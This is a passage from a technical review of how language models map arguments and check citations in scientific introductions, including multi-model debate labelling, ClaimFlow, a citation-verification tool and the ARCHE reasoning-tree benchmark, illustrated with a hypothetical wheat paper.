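The alternative is to ask for all the links at once. *MArgE* (2025), a system for checking claims, includes a prompt that gives the model a text with numbered statements and asks for a list of related pairs, each labelled "support" or "attack". The model can then compare the statements that a given reason might support or attack, and it doesn't have to answer "none" hundreds of times. Das, Vaibhav and colleagues (2025) go further in *End-to-End Argument Mining through Autoregressive Argumentative Structure Prediction*, training a model to produce the statements and their links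 together. But Pirozelli and colleagues argue that language models often fail to keep a long structure consistent in a single pass, so they divided the work into steps. Their method is a reasonable compromise for an introduction, since the model sees the whole text but answers one question at a time.

A program can also select promising pairs before the model labels them, although the resulting graph may still have many links. *LLM-INSTRUCT at UZH Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system that did this for paragraphs in 89 texts that were not scientific papers. It still linked 13,323 of 132,840 possible pairs, about 150 per text, and labelled only 15 of the links as contradictions. The test data had no public reference labels, so it is unclear how many of the links are correct.

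### Context, voting and confidence

Context made little difference to Mistral, but a stronger model can probably use it better, and some statements make no sense without it. For example, the reader needs sentence (3) to know what "them" refers to in "Nobody has tested them in wheat". In the comparison with GPT-5.2, models mistook support for opposition or the reverse in about 430 cases, often in comments that began with a word such as "it" or "that".

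The same study asked each question in four wordings and took a vote. This raised the models' average accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points on the online comments and 2.8 on the debate websites. GPT-5.2 gained only 2.4 and 0.5 points. Asking the Llama models to reason step by step helped the larger ones on the comments but made all of them worse on the debate websites.

A model's confidence can also help filter out false links. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) describes a system for debates that accepts a label only if the model gives it a higher probability than the other two labels combined. With ordinary prompting, about 18% of the attacks the system found were between arguments by the same person, which in a debate are usually false links. Using the probabilities reduced that share to about 7%.

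### Having models debate each link

Baba and Chudziak tested a more elaborate method on 2,407 pairs of statements from the student essays. The two statements in each pair came from the same paragraph, and in about two thirds of the pairs they were unrelated. One model estimates how likely each label is, two others argue for the two most likely labels, and a fourth reads the debate and decides.

| Method | Average F1 | Support | Attack | None |
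|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple prompt | 0.549 | 0.623 | 0.340 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 0.578 | 0.635 | 0.412 | 0.688 |
| Debate on every pair | 0.561 | 0.609 | 0.378 | 0.697 |
| Debate on uncertain pairs only | 0.585 | 0.630 | 0.427 | 0.698 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.522 | 0.610 | 0.167 | 0.788 |

Debating every pair corrected 249 labels but made 236 correct ones wrong. The first model was usually right when it was confident, but a debater could still invent a plausible case for the wrong label. Debating only the 14% of pairs on which the first model was unsure corrected 84 labels and made 48 correct ones wrong.

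Even so, the selective debate beat a single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.007, and the researchers didn't test whether that difference was significant. They also seem to have chosen the confidence threshold using the same pairs they evaluated the method on, which would make it look slightly better than it is. For most users, the stronger model alone is probably the better choice.

The same approach scored much higher on an easier task. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification*, used it to label statements from the same essays as main claims, other claims or premises. Its average F1 was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. So models can often recognize a premise without being able to tell what it is a premise for.

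### Training on labelled links

Fine-tuning can make even a small model good at this kind of task. In *Assisted Debate Builder with Large Language Models*, Faugier, Armetta and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to label relations between arguments and reached an F1 of 90.6%. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored at most 0.132 on Sci-Arg. But they built their tool for debates rather than scientific papers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the fine-tuning and how much from the text.

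Larger fine-tuned models have some of the best results on the standard collections. In *Argument Mining with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq (2025) trained models for the separate stages of argument mining. The models labelled the statements in student essays with an average F1 of 0.895, about four points above the debate method. Baba and Chudziak cite this as the best result on that task, but it doesn't measure how well the models link statements.

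Training also helps models recognize unrelated pairs. In the essay experiment, the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large had the lowest average F1 in the table because it did so badly on attacks, but it was clearly the best at identifying unrelated pairs. A system could therefore use a trained model to discard unrelated pairs and a stronger prompted model to label the rest.

The main obstacle is a lack of suitable training data. Neither Sci-Arg nor Kirschner and colleagues' German corpus covers English introductions from a range of fields. Student essays may be a poor substitute, because students rarely support a claim with a citation or argue from a gap in earlier research.

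## Linking claims to the papers they cite

In the wheat introduction, the authors cite "(refs. 2, 3)" as evidence, but a graph of the introduction alone can't show what those papers found. Following the citations involves four separate tasks, which researchers often treat as one.

Sentence (2) reads: "Fungicides slow it but stop working within three seasons (refs. 2, 3)." Suppose ref. 2 reports a trial of one fungicide on 15 farms, where it halved losses in the first season and had no effect by the end of the third. Ref. 3 is a review article that states that fungicides usually fail within three seasons and cites an older survey for this.

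| Task | Question about sentence (2) | A reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which words does each citation cover? | Ref. 2 covers both halves, ref. 3 only the second |
| Purpose | Why do the authors cite these papers? | To show that the existing treatment is inadequate |
| Cited claim | Which claim in each paper do they mean? | In ref. 2, that the fungicide had no effect by the end of the third season |
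| Check | Does the paper bear out the statement? | Ref. 2 does for one fungicide, and ref. 3 repeats the claim without its own data |

A mistake in one task can cause a mistake in another. A model that assumes both citations cover the whole sentence will search ref. 3 for a statement that fungicides slow the fungus, and may wrongly report an error when it doesn't find one. The wording of (2) doesn't show which half of the sentence each citation covers, because both numbers come at the end. A reader may have to open the cited papers to find out.

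### Which words a citation covers

Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *Ref Verifier*, describe a tool that helps peer reviewers check citations. A program first finds the sentences that contain citations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then works out the scope of each citation:

1. It assigns each citation the exact words that the source is supposed to support. If two citations support the same proposition, both get the same words.
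2. It records any sentences before or after the citation that rest on the same source.
3. It flags unclear references, such as "it" in sentence (2), and rewrites the sentence to make the interpretation explicit.

If the sentence in the wheat paper had read "Fungicides slow it (ref. 2) but stop working within three seasons (ref. 3)", the tool would link each citation to its own half. With both numbers at the end, it would probably link both citations to the whole sentence.

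The program found cited sentences with an F1 of 0.990 on a standard test and a recall of 0.93 on ten PDF papers. Determining which claims each citation covered was harder, and the program attributed claims to citations correctly 86% of the time in eight real manuscripts. Reviewers who tried it reported that it sometimes included unrelated preceding sentences, and that it checked the items in a list one by one when the authors meant them collectively.

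Citing several sources for one clause causes a further problem. Suppose ref. 2 had shown only that fungicides slow the fungus, and ref. 3 only that they later fail. Each paper would support part of sentence (2), and together they would support all of it. A tool that judges each source separately would report two weak citations for a well-supported sentence. Judging the sources only as a group could miss an irrelevant reference among five. Judging them both separately and together would catch both cases.

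### What a citation is for

Researchers usually test models on this task with two collections of labelled citations. ACL-ARC, from computational linguistics, has six labels: background, motivation, uses, extension, comparison or contrast, and future work. SciCite covers several fields and has only three: background, method and result. The citations in (2) are "background" in SciCite, but in ACL-ARC they could also be "motivation", because the failure of fungicides is a reason for the study.

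In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) compared eight prompted open models with two much smaller models, SciBERT and SPECTER, that they had fine-tuned on labelled citations. They also cite a 2025 study by Koloveas and colleagues, who prompted a model and then fine-tuned it.

| Average F1 (%) | ACL-ARC | SciCite |
|---|---|---|
| Bezerra and Amancio, best prompted model | 62 | 76 |
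| Bezerra and Amancio, best fine-tuned model | 70 | 85 |
| Koloveas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B prompted | 63.7 | 78.3 |
| Koloveas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned | 68.5 | 86.8 |

Fine-tuning performed best on both collections in both studies. Bezerra and Amancio's result is more reliable for SciCite than for ACL-ARC, because they scored 1,466 citations from SciCite and only 92 from ACL-ARC.

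Their eight prompted models have 8 to 20 billion parameters. A frontier model might do better, but size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Reading Between the Citations*, Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026) asked Qwen3-Max, a much larger model, to assign the three labels on SciCite, and it scored only 66.1%. The labels are partly conventions, which a model can learn more easily from many examples than from a short instruction. Consistent with this, adding a definition of each label raised F1 on SciCite by 9.5 points for one model and 2.8 for another. Models that reasoned before answering were no more accurate and took 22 to 653 times as long per request.

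Bezerra and Amancio also varied the information in the prompt. Every model did worse without the citation sentence, even when it had the abstracts of both papers. With only the lists of authors, F1 ranged from 9% to 35%. Including abstracts and author lists alongside the sentence helped in some cases, but significantly lowered scores on SciCite when the prompt included three worked examples. The purpose of a citation apparently depends much more on the wording of the citation sentence than on the papers' topics.

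Both collections give each citation one sentence and one label, which makes the task artificially simple. Bezerra and Amancio point to work from 2022 showing that real citations often extend over several sentences and serve several purposes. CiteFuncRanker, a 2026 system, uses a model to rank the possible purposes, so it can return more than one.

None of these labels distinguishes citations that provide evidence from those that don't. Authors also cite papers to be polite, to show that they know the field, or because everyone who writes on the topic cites them. Ref. 1, for example, could be a careful survey of wheat losses or a famous paper that mentions the fungus in passing. Either way, the citing sentence would be the same and "background" would be a correct label. A reader has to open ref. 1 to find out whether it contains any evidence.

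### Finding criticism among the citations

Citations that criticize earlier work may especially interest someone checking an introduction, since they often establish the gap. Ding and colleagues tried to label these automatically in 127 papers on computer vision. For each pair of papers in which one cites the other, a program collects every paragraph containing the citation. Qwen3-Max then writes out the claim in each paragraph and labels it critique, adoption, benchmark (a comparison of results) or neutral. A claim can have several labels unless it is neutral.

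The resulting network has 8,260 claims. About half (4,206) are neutral, and critique is the rarest label, with 723. Ding checked the model by labelling 150 paragraphs by hand, and its average F1 against these labels was 0.892. The model tended to label neutral paragraphs as evaluative, as it did with 11 of the 50 that Ding considered neutral. Only Ding labelled the sample, using the same instructions as the model, so other readers might agree with the model less often.

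The check probably also makes the critique labels look more reliable than they are. Ding and colleagues describe the sample as uniform, but judging from the published scores, the model labelled 46 of the 150 paragraphs (31%) as critiques, compared with 9% of the claims in the whole network. Of the 108 sampled paragraphs that Ding did not consider critiques, the model labelled 5 as critiques. At that rate, about 365 of the critiques in the whole network would be false, which is about half of the 723 the model found. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors, but anyone using the network to list criticisms of a paper should still read the original passages.

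Fixed phrases are also an unreliable guide to criticism. *How Does Research Evolve?* introduces SciTraj, a collection of 573,126 labelled links between papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision. For most types of link, a program searches for sentences with typical wording, such as phrases that challenge earlier work, and a small model checks that the surrounding text supports each match. Human annotators accepted 79.9% of a sample of links, but only 63% of those labelled "dispute". The lower figure was mainly due to wording such as "unlike" or "in contrast to", which authors often use for a difference in method. For example, "Unlike earlier studies, we worked in open fields" doesn't dispute anything those studies found. The sample contained only 15 disputes, so the 63% is approximate.

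SciTraj is also less useful for following citations than its size suggests, because many of its links probably connect papers that don't cite each other. Its creators extended many links to other papers with similar content. They found only 138,049 real citations within the collection, though they lacked reference lists for about a third of the papers.

### Which claim the authors mean

A citation normally points to a whole paper, which may contain dozens of claims. The cross-document links that Ruosch and colleagues scored in Sci-Arg end at the citation and don't identify a claim in the cited paper. *ClaimFlow* (Pramanick, Hou and colleagues, 2026) links individual claims across papers. Its collection, which Verma and colleagues used to test their claim detector, contains language-processing papers from 1979 to 2025. The first version had 304 papers. The latest has 1,617, with 5,689 claims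 and 4,871 relations between claims in different papers.

Annotators took the claims from abstracts, introductions and conclusions, where authors usually state their main claims most explicitly. For each relation, they read the cited claim, the citing claim, the sentence containing the citation, and the sentences immediately before and after it, then chose one of five labels. The table gives scores from the first version of the collection for GPT-4o with four worked examples and for a fine-tuned SciBERT. The last column gives the share of each relation in a much larger set of papers that Pramanick and colleagues labelled automatically.

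| Relation | What the citing claim does | GPT-4o (F1) | SciBERT (F1) | Share of relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Gives evidence that reinforces the cited claim | 0.80 | 0.78 | 20.6% |
| Extend | Applies the cited claim to new settings, data or tasks | 0.76 | 0.70 | 14.4% |
| Qualify | Limits the conditions under which the cited claim holds | 0.75 | 0.69 | 4.5% |
| Refute | Gives evidence or arguments against the cited claim | 0.78 | 0.76 | 2.4% |
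| Background | Mentions the cited claim without evaluating it | 0.83 | 0.82 | 58.2% |

GPT-4o's average was 0.78 with the four examples and 0.61 without any. The best average on the latest version is 0.81.

The scores for the rarer relations may be unstable. A program that always chose the most common label had an average precision of 0.18 on the first version, which implies that about 90% of the test items had that label. If so, the other four relations had only about a dozen test items between them. The published 0.18 could also be a mistake, since "background" makes up a much smaller share of the larger set.

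In ClaimFlow, "support" means that the citing paper provides new evidence for a claim in the cited paper. Support within an introduction runs in the opposite direction. The wheat paper cites ref. 2 to support its own statement about fungicides, but it provides no new evidence for the claim in ref. 2. The correct label is therefore "background", even though ref. 2 is the best evidence the paper cites for that statement. For this reason, the 58.2% of relations labelled "background" doesn't measure the share of decorative citations.

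SciBERT did much better when it was given the claims on both sides. Its F1 was 0.51 with only the text around the citation, 0.56 with the cited claim added, and 0.75 with the citing claim as well. But annotators had already picked out these claims. In practice, a system has to find them itself, and picking the wrong one can change the relation. For example, ref. 2 also found that the fungicide halved losses in its first season. If a system matched "stop working within three seasons" to that finding, it might conclude that the wheat paper qualifies ref. 2, when the paper only repeats it. Pramanick and colleagues attribute about 15% of the errors they examined to choosing the wrong cited claim.

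*AskChem* (2026), an index of 2.4 million chemistry claims, also links claims directly, with relations that include "cites as evidence" and "contradicts". Each claim comes with an exact quotation and an identifier for its source, so the links are easy to check. In a sample, 143 of 146 links had the right type, but this doesn't measure how many links the system missed.

### Why refutations go missing

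In about 30% of the errors that Pramanick and colleagues describe, the models confused "extend" with "qualify". The two often occur together, when authors apply a claim to a new setting and find that it holds only under certain conditions. In another 20% or so, the models labelled indirect or cautious support as "background". In roughly another 10%, they chose "background" because context was missing.

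Refutations are easy to miss because scientists often disagree politely. Suppose a later paper reported: "In our trials, the fungicide remained effective for six seasons, whereas earlier work observed a more rapid decline." This contradicts ref. 2 without using a word such as "not" or "wrong". Models most often label such a refutation as a qualification, and this mistake accounts for about 15% of all errors. If the wording is hedged further, a model may label it "background", and the disagreement will be missing from the graph.

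In their larger analysis, Pramanick and colleagues used SciBERT to find claims in 13,358 papers and GPT-4o to label the relations between those claims. They found that no other paper took up 63.5% of the claims, and only 11.1% were qualified or refuted. The true share of challenged claims could be higher if the models missed polite disagreements.

The 63.5% figure probably overestimates the share of claims that are never used again, because it leaves out citations from papers outside the collection and the newest papers have had little time to be cited. Both percentages are identical in the first and latest versions of *ClaimFlow*, so the researchers probably didn't repeat the analysis after enlarging the hand-labelled collection.

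### Whether the cited paper bears the claim out

Mocan and colleagues' tool checks a source by confirming that the reference exists, looking for a free copy of the full text, and giving that text to GPT-5.6 Terra along with the claim. The model returns the relevant passages, an explanation and one of four verdicts: supported, partially supported, not supported (meaning that the source contradicts the claim), or not enough information.

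When a program finds cautious expressions such as "suggests" or "may indicate" in the citing sentence, the model applies a less strict standard. If the sentence in the wheat paper were "some fungicides may stop working within three seasons", the trial in ref. 2 would be enough to support it. The sentence is about fungicides in general, so "partially supported" is a fair verdict on ref. 2. Because the standard depends on the wording of the citing sentence, the tool can still flag a confident claim that cites a cautiously worded source.

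Mocan and colleagues tested the steps separately and then together.

| Step | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a free full text | 992 references | 57.6% found |
| Finding the evidence in an abstract | 64 claims | 98% found |
| Finding the evidence in a full paper | 65 citations | 68% found |
| Giving the right verdict | 145 pairs of claims and sources in eight manuscripts | 71% correct |

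The 71% is hard to interpret because most of the citations were sound. The annotator appears to have judged 118 of the 145 pairs as supported, in which case a program that always answered "supported" would have been right 81% of the time. The tool's most common error was being too cautious, as it answered "partially supported" for 25 of those 118. Reviewers who tried it noticed the same tendency and said small differences in terminology often caused it. One would have changed about a third of the "partially supported" verdicts to "supported".

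A tool like this is mainly useful for catching bad citations, but the eight manuscripts contained too few to test that. Mocan and colleagues also tested the tool on a separate collection of biomedical citations that contains more bad ones, giving it the evidence that human annotators had marked. Its accuracy was 72% if "partially supported" counted as supported, and 32% if it counted as "not enough information". The figures differ because the collection has no category for partial support. It groups oversimplified claims, which the tool often labels "partially supported", with contradicted ones.

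Some errors also come from the search for evidence. On 100 of these citations, GPT-5.6 Terra was right 73% of the time when given the human-marked passages and 64% of the time when given passages that an earlier version of the search had found.

The whole process took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, mostly spent finding and downloading papers. The 11 reviewers who tried the tool gave it a median of 6 out of 7 for usefulness, but they strongly agreed that they would recheck a "not supported" verdict themselves. Rechecking seems right, since one person annotated all eight manuscripts and nobody has measured whether a second annotator would give the same verdicts.

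### Paywalls and abstracts

The tool found the full text of 86% of references in computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. The rate for a paper on wheat genetics might well be close to the biomedical one. Of the 421 references the tool failed to find, 231 had no free copy anywhere. In some cases it retrieved only the first pages of a paywalled paper, didn't find the evidence there, and reported the claim as "not supported". A reviewer who trusted that verdict would wrongly criticize the citation.

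The obvious substitute for the full text is the abstract, which is usually free. Li and colleagues also gave their models abstracts. The tool's 98% success rate on abstracts comes from a test that included only claims whose evidence annotators had already found in the abstract, so it doesn't measure how often that evidence is missing. Tan and colleagues give a better idea of what is lost, since they found lower coverage for abstracts than for full texts.

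Numbers and conditions are especially likely to be missing from an abstract. The abstract of ref. 2 might say that the fungicide "lost effectiveness over the trial" without mentioning three seasons. The correct verdict would then be "not enough information", and a system that works from abstracts should return it often.

### Second-hand evidence

Authors often cite a paper that only repeats a claim from another source. Ref. 3, for example, repeats a claim whose evidence is in the older survey. A model that searches ref. 3 will find a sentence almost identical to the statement in the wheat paper and will probably return "supported". That verdict is correct about the wording, but it was reached without checking any data.

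Citation chains can be long. Mocan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Steven Greenberg, who traced an unfounded claim about muscle damage through a network of 242 papers. The claim gained authority because authors kept citing each other. Checking each citation against its immediate source might not have exposed the problem, because many of those sources did make the claim.

Separating own claims from reported claims partly solves this problem. Once a model has found the matching passage in the cited paper, it can decide whether the claim is that paper's own finding or is attributed to another source. If it is attributed, the system can follow the citations until it reaches data or a paper it can't obtain. Each further step may lead to a paywall. If a system could obtain 57.6% of papers at each step, it would complete two steps only about a third of the time.

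### Citations the argument depends on

An introduction can have dozens of citations, and most errors in them would leave the paper's conclusion intact. In *How Do Empirical Biomedical Research Articles Argue?*, Schneider (2024) describes the *keystone citation*, an idea she developed with Yuanxi Fu to identify the exceptions. A keystone citation is one that the paper's main argument depends on. It is named after the stone at the top of an arch, because damage to that stone can threaten the whole structure.

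In their framework, a paper presents at least one main finding and a logical argument for it. Readers accept or reject the finding based on that argument. Authors can cite earlier papers as evidence, and a citation is a keystone if the argument fails without that evidence. The framework is meant for cases where a cited paper turns out to be wrong or outdated, or is retracted. High-school students have used it to audit citations of a well-known retracted paper. Schneider's group also applied it to about 300 citations of a computational chemistry protocol to find out which papers a fault in the protocol's code had affected.

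None of the citations in the wheat introduction is a keystone. The evidence for the main finding, that gene G protects wheat, is the authors' own trial, in which the plants stayed healthy for five seasons. That result would stand even if refs. 1 to 4 were all retracted. But a citation in the methods section could be a keystone, for example if it supported the test used to confirm that the fungus was present in the fields. If that test doesn't work, the plants may have stayed healthy only because the fungus never reached them. Schneider makes the same point about biomedical papers, where citations in the methods and results are often particularly important because they justify materials, methods or steps in the reasoning. A model that reads only the introduction will miss these citations.

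The same idea applies to the introduction's conclusion, that inserting the gene was sensible to try. Ref. 4 matters most here, because without the rice result the introduction gives a serious problem and an untested idea, but no reason to expect the idea to work. A purpose classifier could easily label ref. 4 as "background", the same label it might give a decorative citation, so purpose labels can't identify keystones without a graph of the argument.

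Ref. 3 matters much less, because the trial in ref. 2 is separate evidence that at least one fungicide stops working. If the review had taken its claim from ref. 2 instead of the older survey, sentence (2) would still have two citations, but the only evidence behind them would be a trial of one fungicide on 15 farms.

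## Reconstructing the whole chain of reasoning

Support and attack links leave out the type of inference behind each step and the authors' unstated premises. Li and colleagues' ARCHE benchmark requires a model to supply both, along with any intermediate conclusions.

### Three kinds of inference

The types come from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that all valid reasoning is one of three kinds or a combination of them.

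- **Deduction** applies a general rule to a case. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true.
- **Induction** generalizes from particular cases.
- **Abduction** infers a hypothesis that would explain an observation.

Unlike deduction, induction and abduction make a conclusion probable at best. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) treats this difference as fundamental. In induction, for example, rice, barley and maize may all behave alike, but wheat may still be an exception.

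In an ARCHE tree, each conclusion rests on a pair of premises, and each premise has a label for its role. There are six labels, two for each kind of inference.

| Inference | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | *Rule:* if a resistance gene lasts in rice, it lasts in wheat | *Case:* gene G lasts in rice | Gene G lasts in wheat |
| Induction | *Common:* resistance genes have outlasted fungicides in every cereal tested | *Case:* they did so in rice | Resistance genes outlast fungicides in cereals generally |
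| Abduction | *Phenomenon:* wheat with gene G stayed healthy for five seasons | *Knowledge:* resistance genes stop fungi from infecting plants | Gene G protects the wheat |

The induction pair is odd because one of its premises has to be the common pattern, which people normally conclude from the cases. The prompt requires exactly one premise of each kind, so an inference from rice, barley and maize to cereals in general breaks the rules because it has three cases and no common pattern among its premises. The paper's appendix allows several cases but still requires the common pattern.

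The last step of an introduction is also hard to classify. Authors usually conclude that a study is worth doing, which is neither a generalization nor an explanation. This step can be a deduction if someone supplies a rule such as "if a crop lacks lasting protection and a promising gene exists, the gene is worth testing", but authors rarely write such rules down.

### From an introduction to a tree

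The 70 papers appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, half in biology and half in the physical sciences. Before the test, GPT-4o split every sentence of the introductions and the cited abstracts into "viewpoints", each a single idea or fact. On average, an introduction contains 77 viewpoints and the abstracts it cites contain another 476. The splitting can introduce errors. For example, one sentence describes a class of porous materials as metal nodes and organic ligands "connected in infinite arrays", but in GPT-4o's version the materials themselves are connected in infinite arrays.

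The model under test receives the introduction and the viewpoints, and returns what Li and colleagues call a Reasoning Logic Tree. The main rules are:

1. Each statement has three numbers that identify its source. (4, 0, 0) is the fourth sentence of the introduction, (4, 2, 0) is the second viewpoint in that sentence, and (4, 2, 3) is the third viewpoint from the second paper that the sentence cites. (0, 0, 0) marks a statement that the model added.
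2. Each conclusion rests on one complete pair of premises.
3. The tree has a single root, which is the paper's central research idea, and every other statement leads to it.
4. If a step is too large for one pair, the model adds intermediate conclusions.

A program then looks for structural faults, such as several roots, circular reasoning or statements that lead nowhere. If it finds any, it sends the tree back to the same model with instructions to correct them. This happened to 53% of DeepSeek-R1's trees and 83% of Claude Opus 4's, and the average across the ten models was 67%.

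### A flawed tree about seawater

Li and colleagues show a bad tree for a paper about using sunlight to turn carbon dissolved in seawater into fuel. The table shortens the tree's statements and replaces its numbering with letters.

| Conclusion | Premises and labels | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| A. If capturing carbon from air is costly, we need alternatives | Carbon capture is crucial (rule) | No case |
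| B. Air capture is currently costly | Air capture is costly (case) | No rule |
| C. We need alternatives | A (rule), B (case) | None |
| D. Seawater holds a lot of carbon and absorbs more | Two facts about seawater (both case) | No common pattern |
| E. Seawater has potential for large-scale capture | D (common) | No case |
| F. Solar devices can convert dissolved carbon | Two facts about the devices (both phenomenon) | No knowledge |
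| G. Solar devices suit sustainable conversion | F (knowledge) | No phenomenon |
| H. Solar devices for seawater carbon are a viable research direction | C, E and G (all case) | No rule |

Only C has a complete pair, so at most one step in eight can count as correct.

Some of these faults are harmless. B repeats its own premise, probably because the prompt requires cases in the form "Currently there is ..." and the model added a new statement instead of rewording the old one. D joins two facts, which is valid, but none of the six labels fits it. E didn't need an inference, because the paper's introduction already states that seawater could support capture on a scale of trillions of tons.

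A and H are worse. The importance of carbon capture is no reason to believe A, and nothing in H connects the three premises to the proposal. Each deduction uses one rule and one case, so repairing H requires handling the three premises one at a time and adding two new rules (in italics).

| Step | Rule | Case | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *If we need alternatives to air capture, any source with potential for large-scale capture is worth using* | C | Any source with potential for large-scale capture is worth using |
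| 2 | Conclusion of step 1 | E | Seawater is worth using |
| 3 | *If a carbon source is worth using, any device suited to converting its carbon is worth developing* | Conclusion of step 2 | Any device suited to converting seawater carbon is worth developing |
| 4 | Conclusion of step 3 | G | Solar devices for seawater carbon are worth developing |

The repaired tree has eleven steps. If a judge accepted the four new steps and C, the share of correct steps would rise from 12.5% to 45%, although the argument has hardly changed.

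It would also still be the wrong argument. The example appears to come from *Solar-driven selective conversion of millimolar dissolved carbon to fuels* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025). According to the abstract, efficient conversion is very hard because still seawater contains almost no carbon dioxide as such, and what there is moves slowly. The researchers therefore produce carbon dioxide on the spot by acidifying the bicarbonate in the water. The tree mentions acidification once, as a fact about floating devices, and omits the difficulty it solves, so even if every step were valid, a reader would not learn why the researchers did this study.

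Li and colleagues contrast this tree with a better one, about a ruthenium crystal that cracks under light. All 13 of its steps have complete pairs, but some of the labels fit poorly. In one "induction", the case is that many kinds of crystal move when light hits them. The "common pattern" is that only two crystals of the ruthenium type have changed their structure completely under light, and neither visibly moved. The conclusion is that new crystals of this type are likely to change completely and move, but the two earlier crystals are, if anything, a reason to doubt that they will move.

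### Coverage and accuracy

Two measures summarize each tree. For **Entity Coverage**, OpenAI's o3 reads the introduction, writes down the core idea, and lists the key concepts in it, usually eight to ten. Coverage is the share of these concepts that the tree contains:

Entity Coverage = core concepts found in the tree / all core concepts

**Reasoning Edge Accuracy** is the share of steps that are correct. Despite the name, its unit is a whole step, meaning a conclusion with its premises. A step without a complete pair counts as wrong automatically. For the others, three models vote on whether the conclusion follows from the premises:

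Reasoning Edge Accuracy = steps accepted by the vote / all steps attempted

If o3 lists eight concepts and the tree contains six of them, coverage is 75%. If four of the tree's ten steps are malformed and the judges reject three more, accuracy is 30%. The two scores need to be read together, because a model could reach 100% accuracy by returning just one obviously valid step.

The paper defines coverage differently in the main text, where only concepts in accepted steps count, and in the appendix, where any concept in the connected part of the tree counts. The two models with the fewest accepted steps also have the lowest coverage, which fits the main text's definition better.

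### Results for ten models

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Steps per paper | Accepted steps per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.4% | 54.1% | 13.2 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 56.7% | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| o3 | 35.6% | 60.5% | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| Grok 3 | 33.1% | 53.8% | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 28.8% | 53.1% | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 (thinking) | 28.2% | 55.3% | 8.6 | 2.5 |
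| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.2% | 69.7% | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| Grok 4 | 22.2% | 61.7% | 20.1 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.1% | 28.7% | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 24.3% | 9.2 | 1.2 |

Every model averaged fewer than six accepted steps per introduction, and the introductions average about 31 sentences. Li and colleagues consider this a substantial shortfall, but its size is hard to judge because nobody has counted the inferences in these introductions, and many of the sentences only give background. The better example in the paper has 13 steps.

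The overall scores for o3 and Doubao may be too low. Each field supplied 35 papers, so a model's overall score should equal the average of its scores in the two fields, but for these two models it doesn't. The numbers would fit if only about a dozen of each model's biology trees had counted. Weighting the fields equally would raise o3's accuracy to 38.3% and Doubao's to 34.4%.

Li and colleagues also report that models with higher coverage have lower accuracy. This trade-off holds among the leaders, where Claude Opus 4 has the best coverage and modest accuracy, and the "thinking" Gemini has the best accuracy and modest coverage. But leaders on two measures always show this pattern, because a model that scores lower than another on both doesn't count as a leader. Across all ten models, the two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5, much of it due to DeepSeek-R1 and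 GPT-4o, which are near the bottom on both.

### Bad reasoning or bad formatting

Li and colleagues conclude that the models "still lack a genuine grasp of reasoning itself". But the seawater tree suggests that models may lose many of their points for breaking the pairing rules. The paper also reports accuracy on well-formed steps alone for each kind of inference. Dividing the overall accuracy by these figures gives a rough estimate of the share of steps that were well formed.

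| Model | Accuracy, all steps | Accuracy, well-formed steps | Estimated share of steps that are well formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 33.1% | 74–87% | 38–45% |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 57–63% | 25–28% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.2% | 42–59% | 41–57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.4% | 56–73% | 57–75% |
| o3 | 35.6% | 40–57% | 62–89% |

The last column is an estimate that Li and colleagues don't report. It assumes that both accuracy figures are averaged over steps in the same way, which may not be true.

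On this estimate, only about two fifths of Grok 3's steps and a quarter of GPT-4o's had a valid pair of premises. The judges accepted roughly four in five of Grok 3's well-formed steps. Most of o3's steps were well formed, but the judges rejected about half of those. Grok 3 and o3 have almost the same overall accuracy, so a low score alone doesn't show whether a model's steps were badly formed or were well formed but rejected by the judges.

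Li and colleagues reworded the prompt several times and the errors persisted, so they attribute the errors to a failure to grasp the structure of the three kinds of inference. They could argue that someone who offers three cases and no rule hasn't understood deduction. That describes H in the seawater tree well, but it fits B and D poorly, because their reasoning is trivial and the only mistake is in the notation. The induction pair requires something that ordinary inductions lack, so a model that understood induction well might violate that requirement more often.

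Other evidence also suggests that the notation is a large part of the problem. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* reports that models draw simple inductive and abductive inferences with high accuracy when a single hypothesis is enough. The puzzles were artificial and far simpler than a research paper, but a model with no grasp of the two kinds of inference should fail them too.

The repair stage may also have missed the most common fault, incomplete pairs. The appendix lists them among the faults the program detects, but the main text doesn't. GPT-4o's trees passed the check at the first attempt for 39% of the papers. If the check had covered pairs, every step in those trees would have been well formed, and GPT-4o's share of well-formed steps could hardly be as low as a quarter. So the program probably let malformed pairs through and never sent many of the trees back for correction.

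ARCHE's prompt contains no complete worked tree. As described earlier, a few examples can help a lot with labelling, so the obvious experiment is to add some worked trees to the prompt. Until someone does, ARCHE mostly measures whether a model can reason in an unfamiliar notation it knows only from a description. The result shouldn't be dismissed entirely, though, because for most of the models the judges also rejected 40% or more of the well-formed steps.

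### Premises that the model supplies

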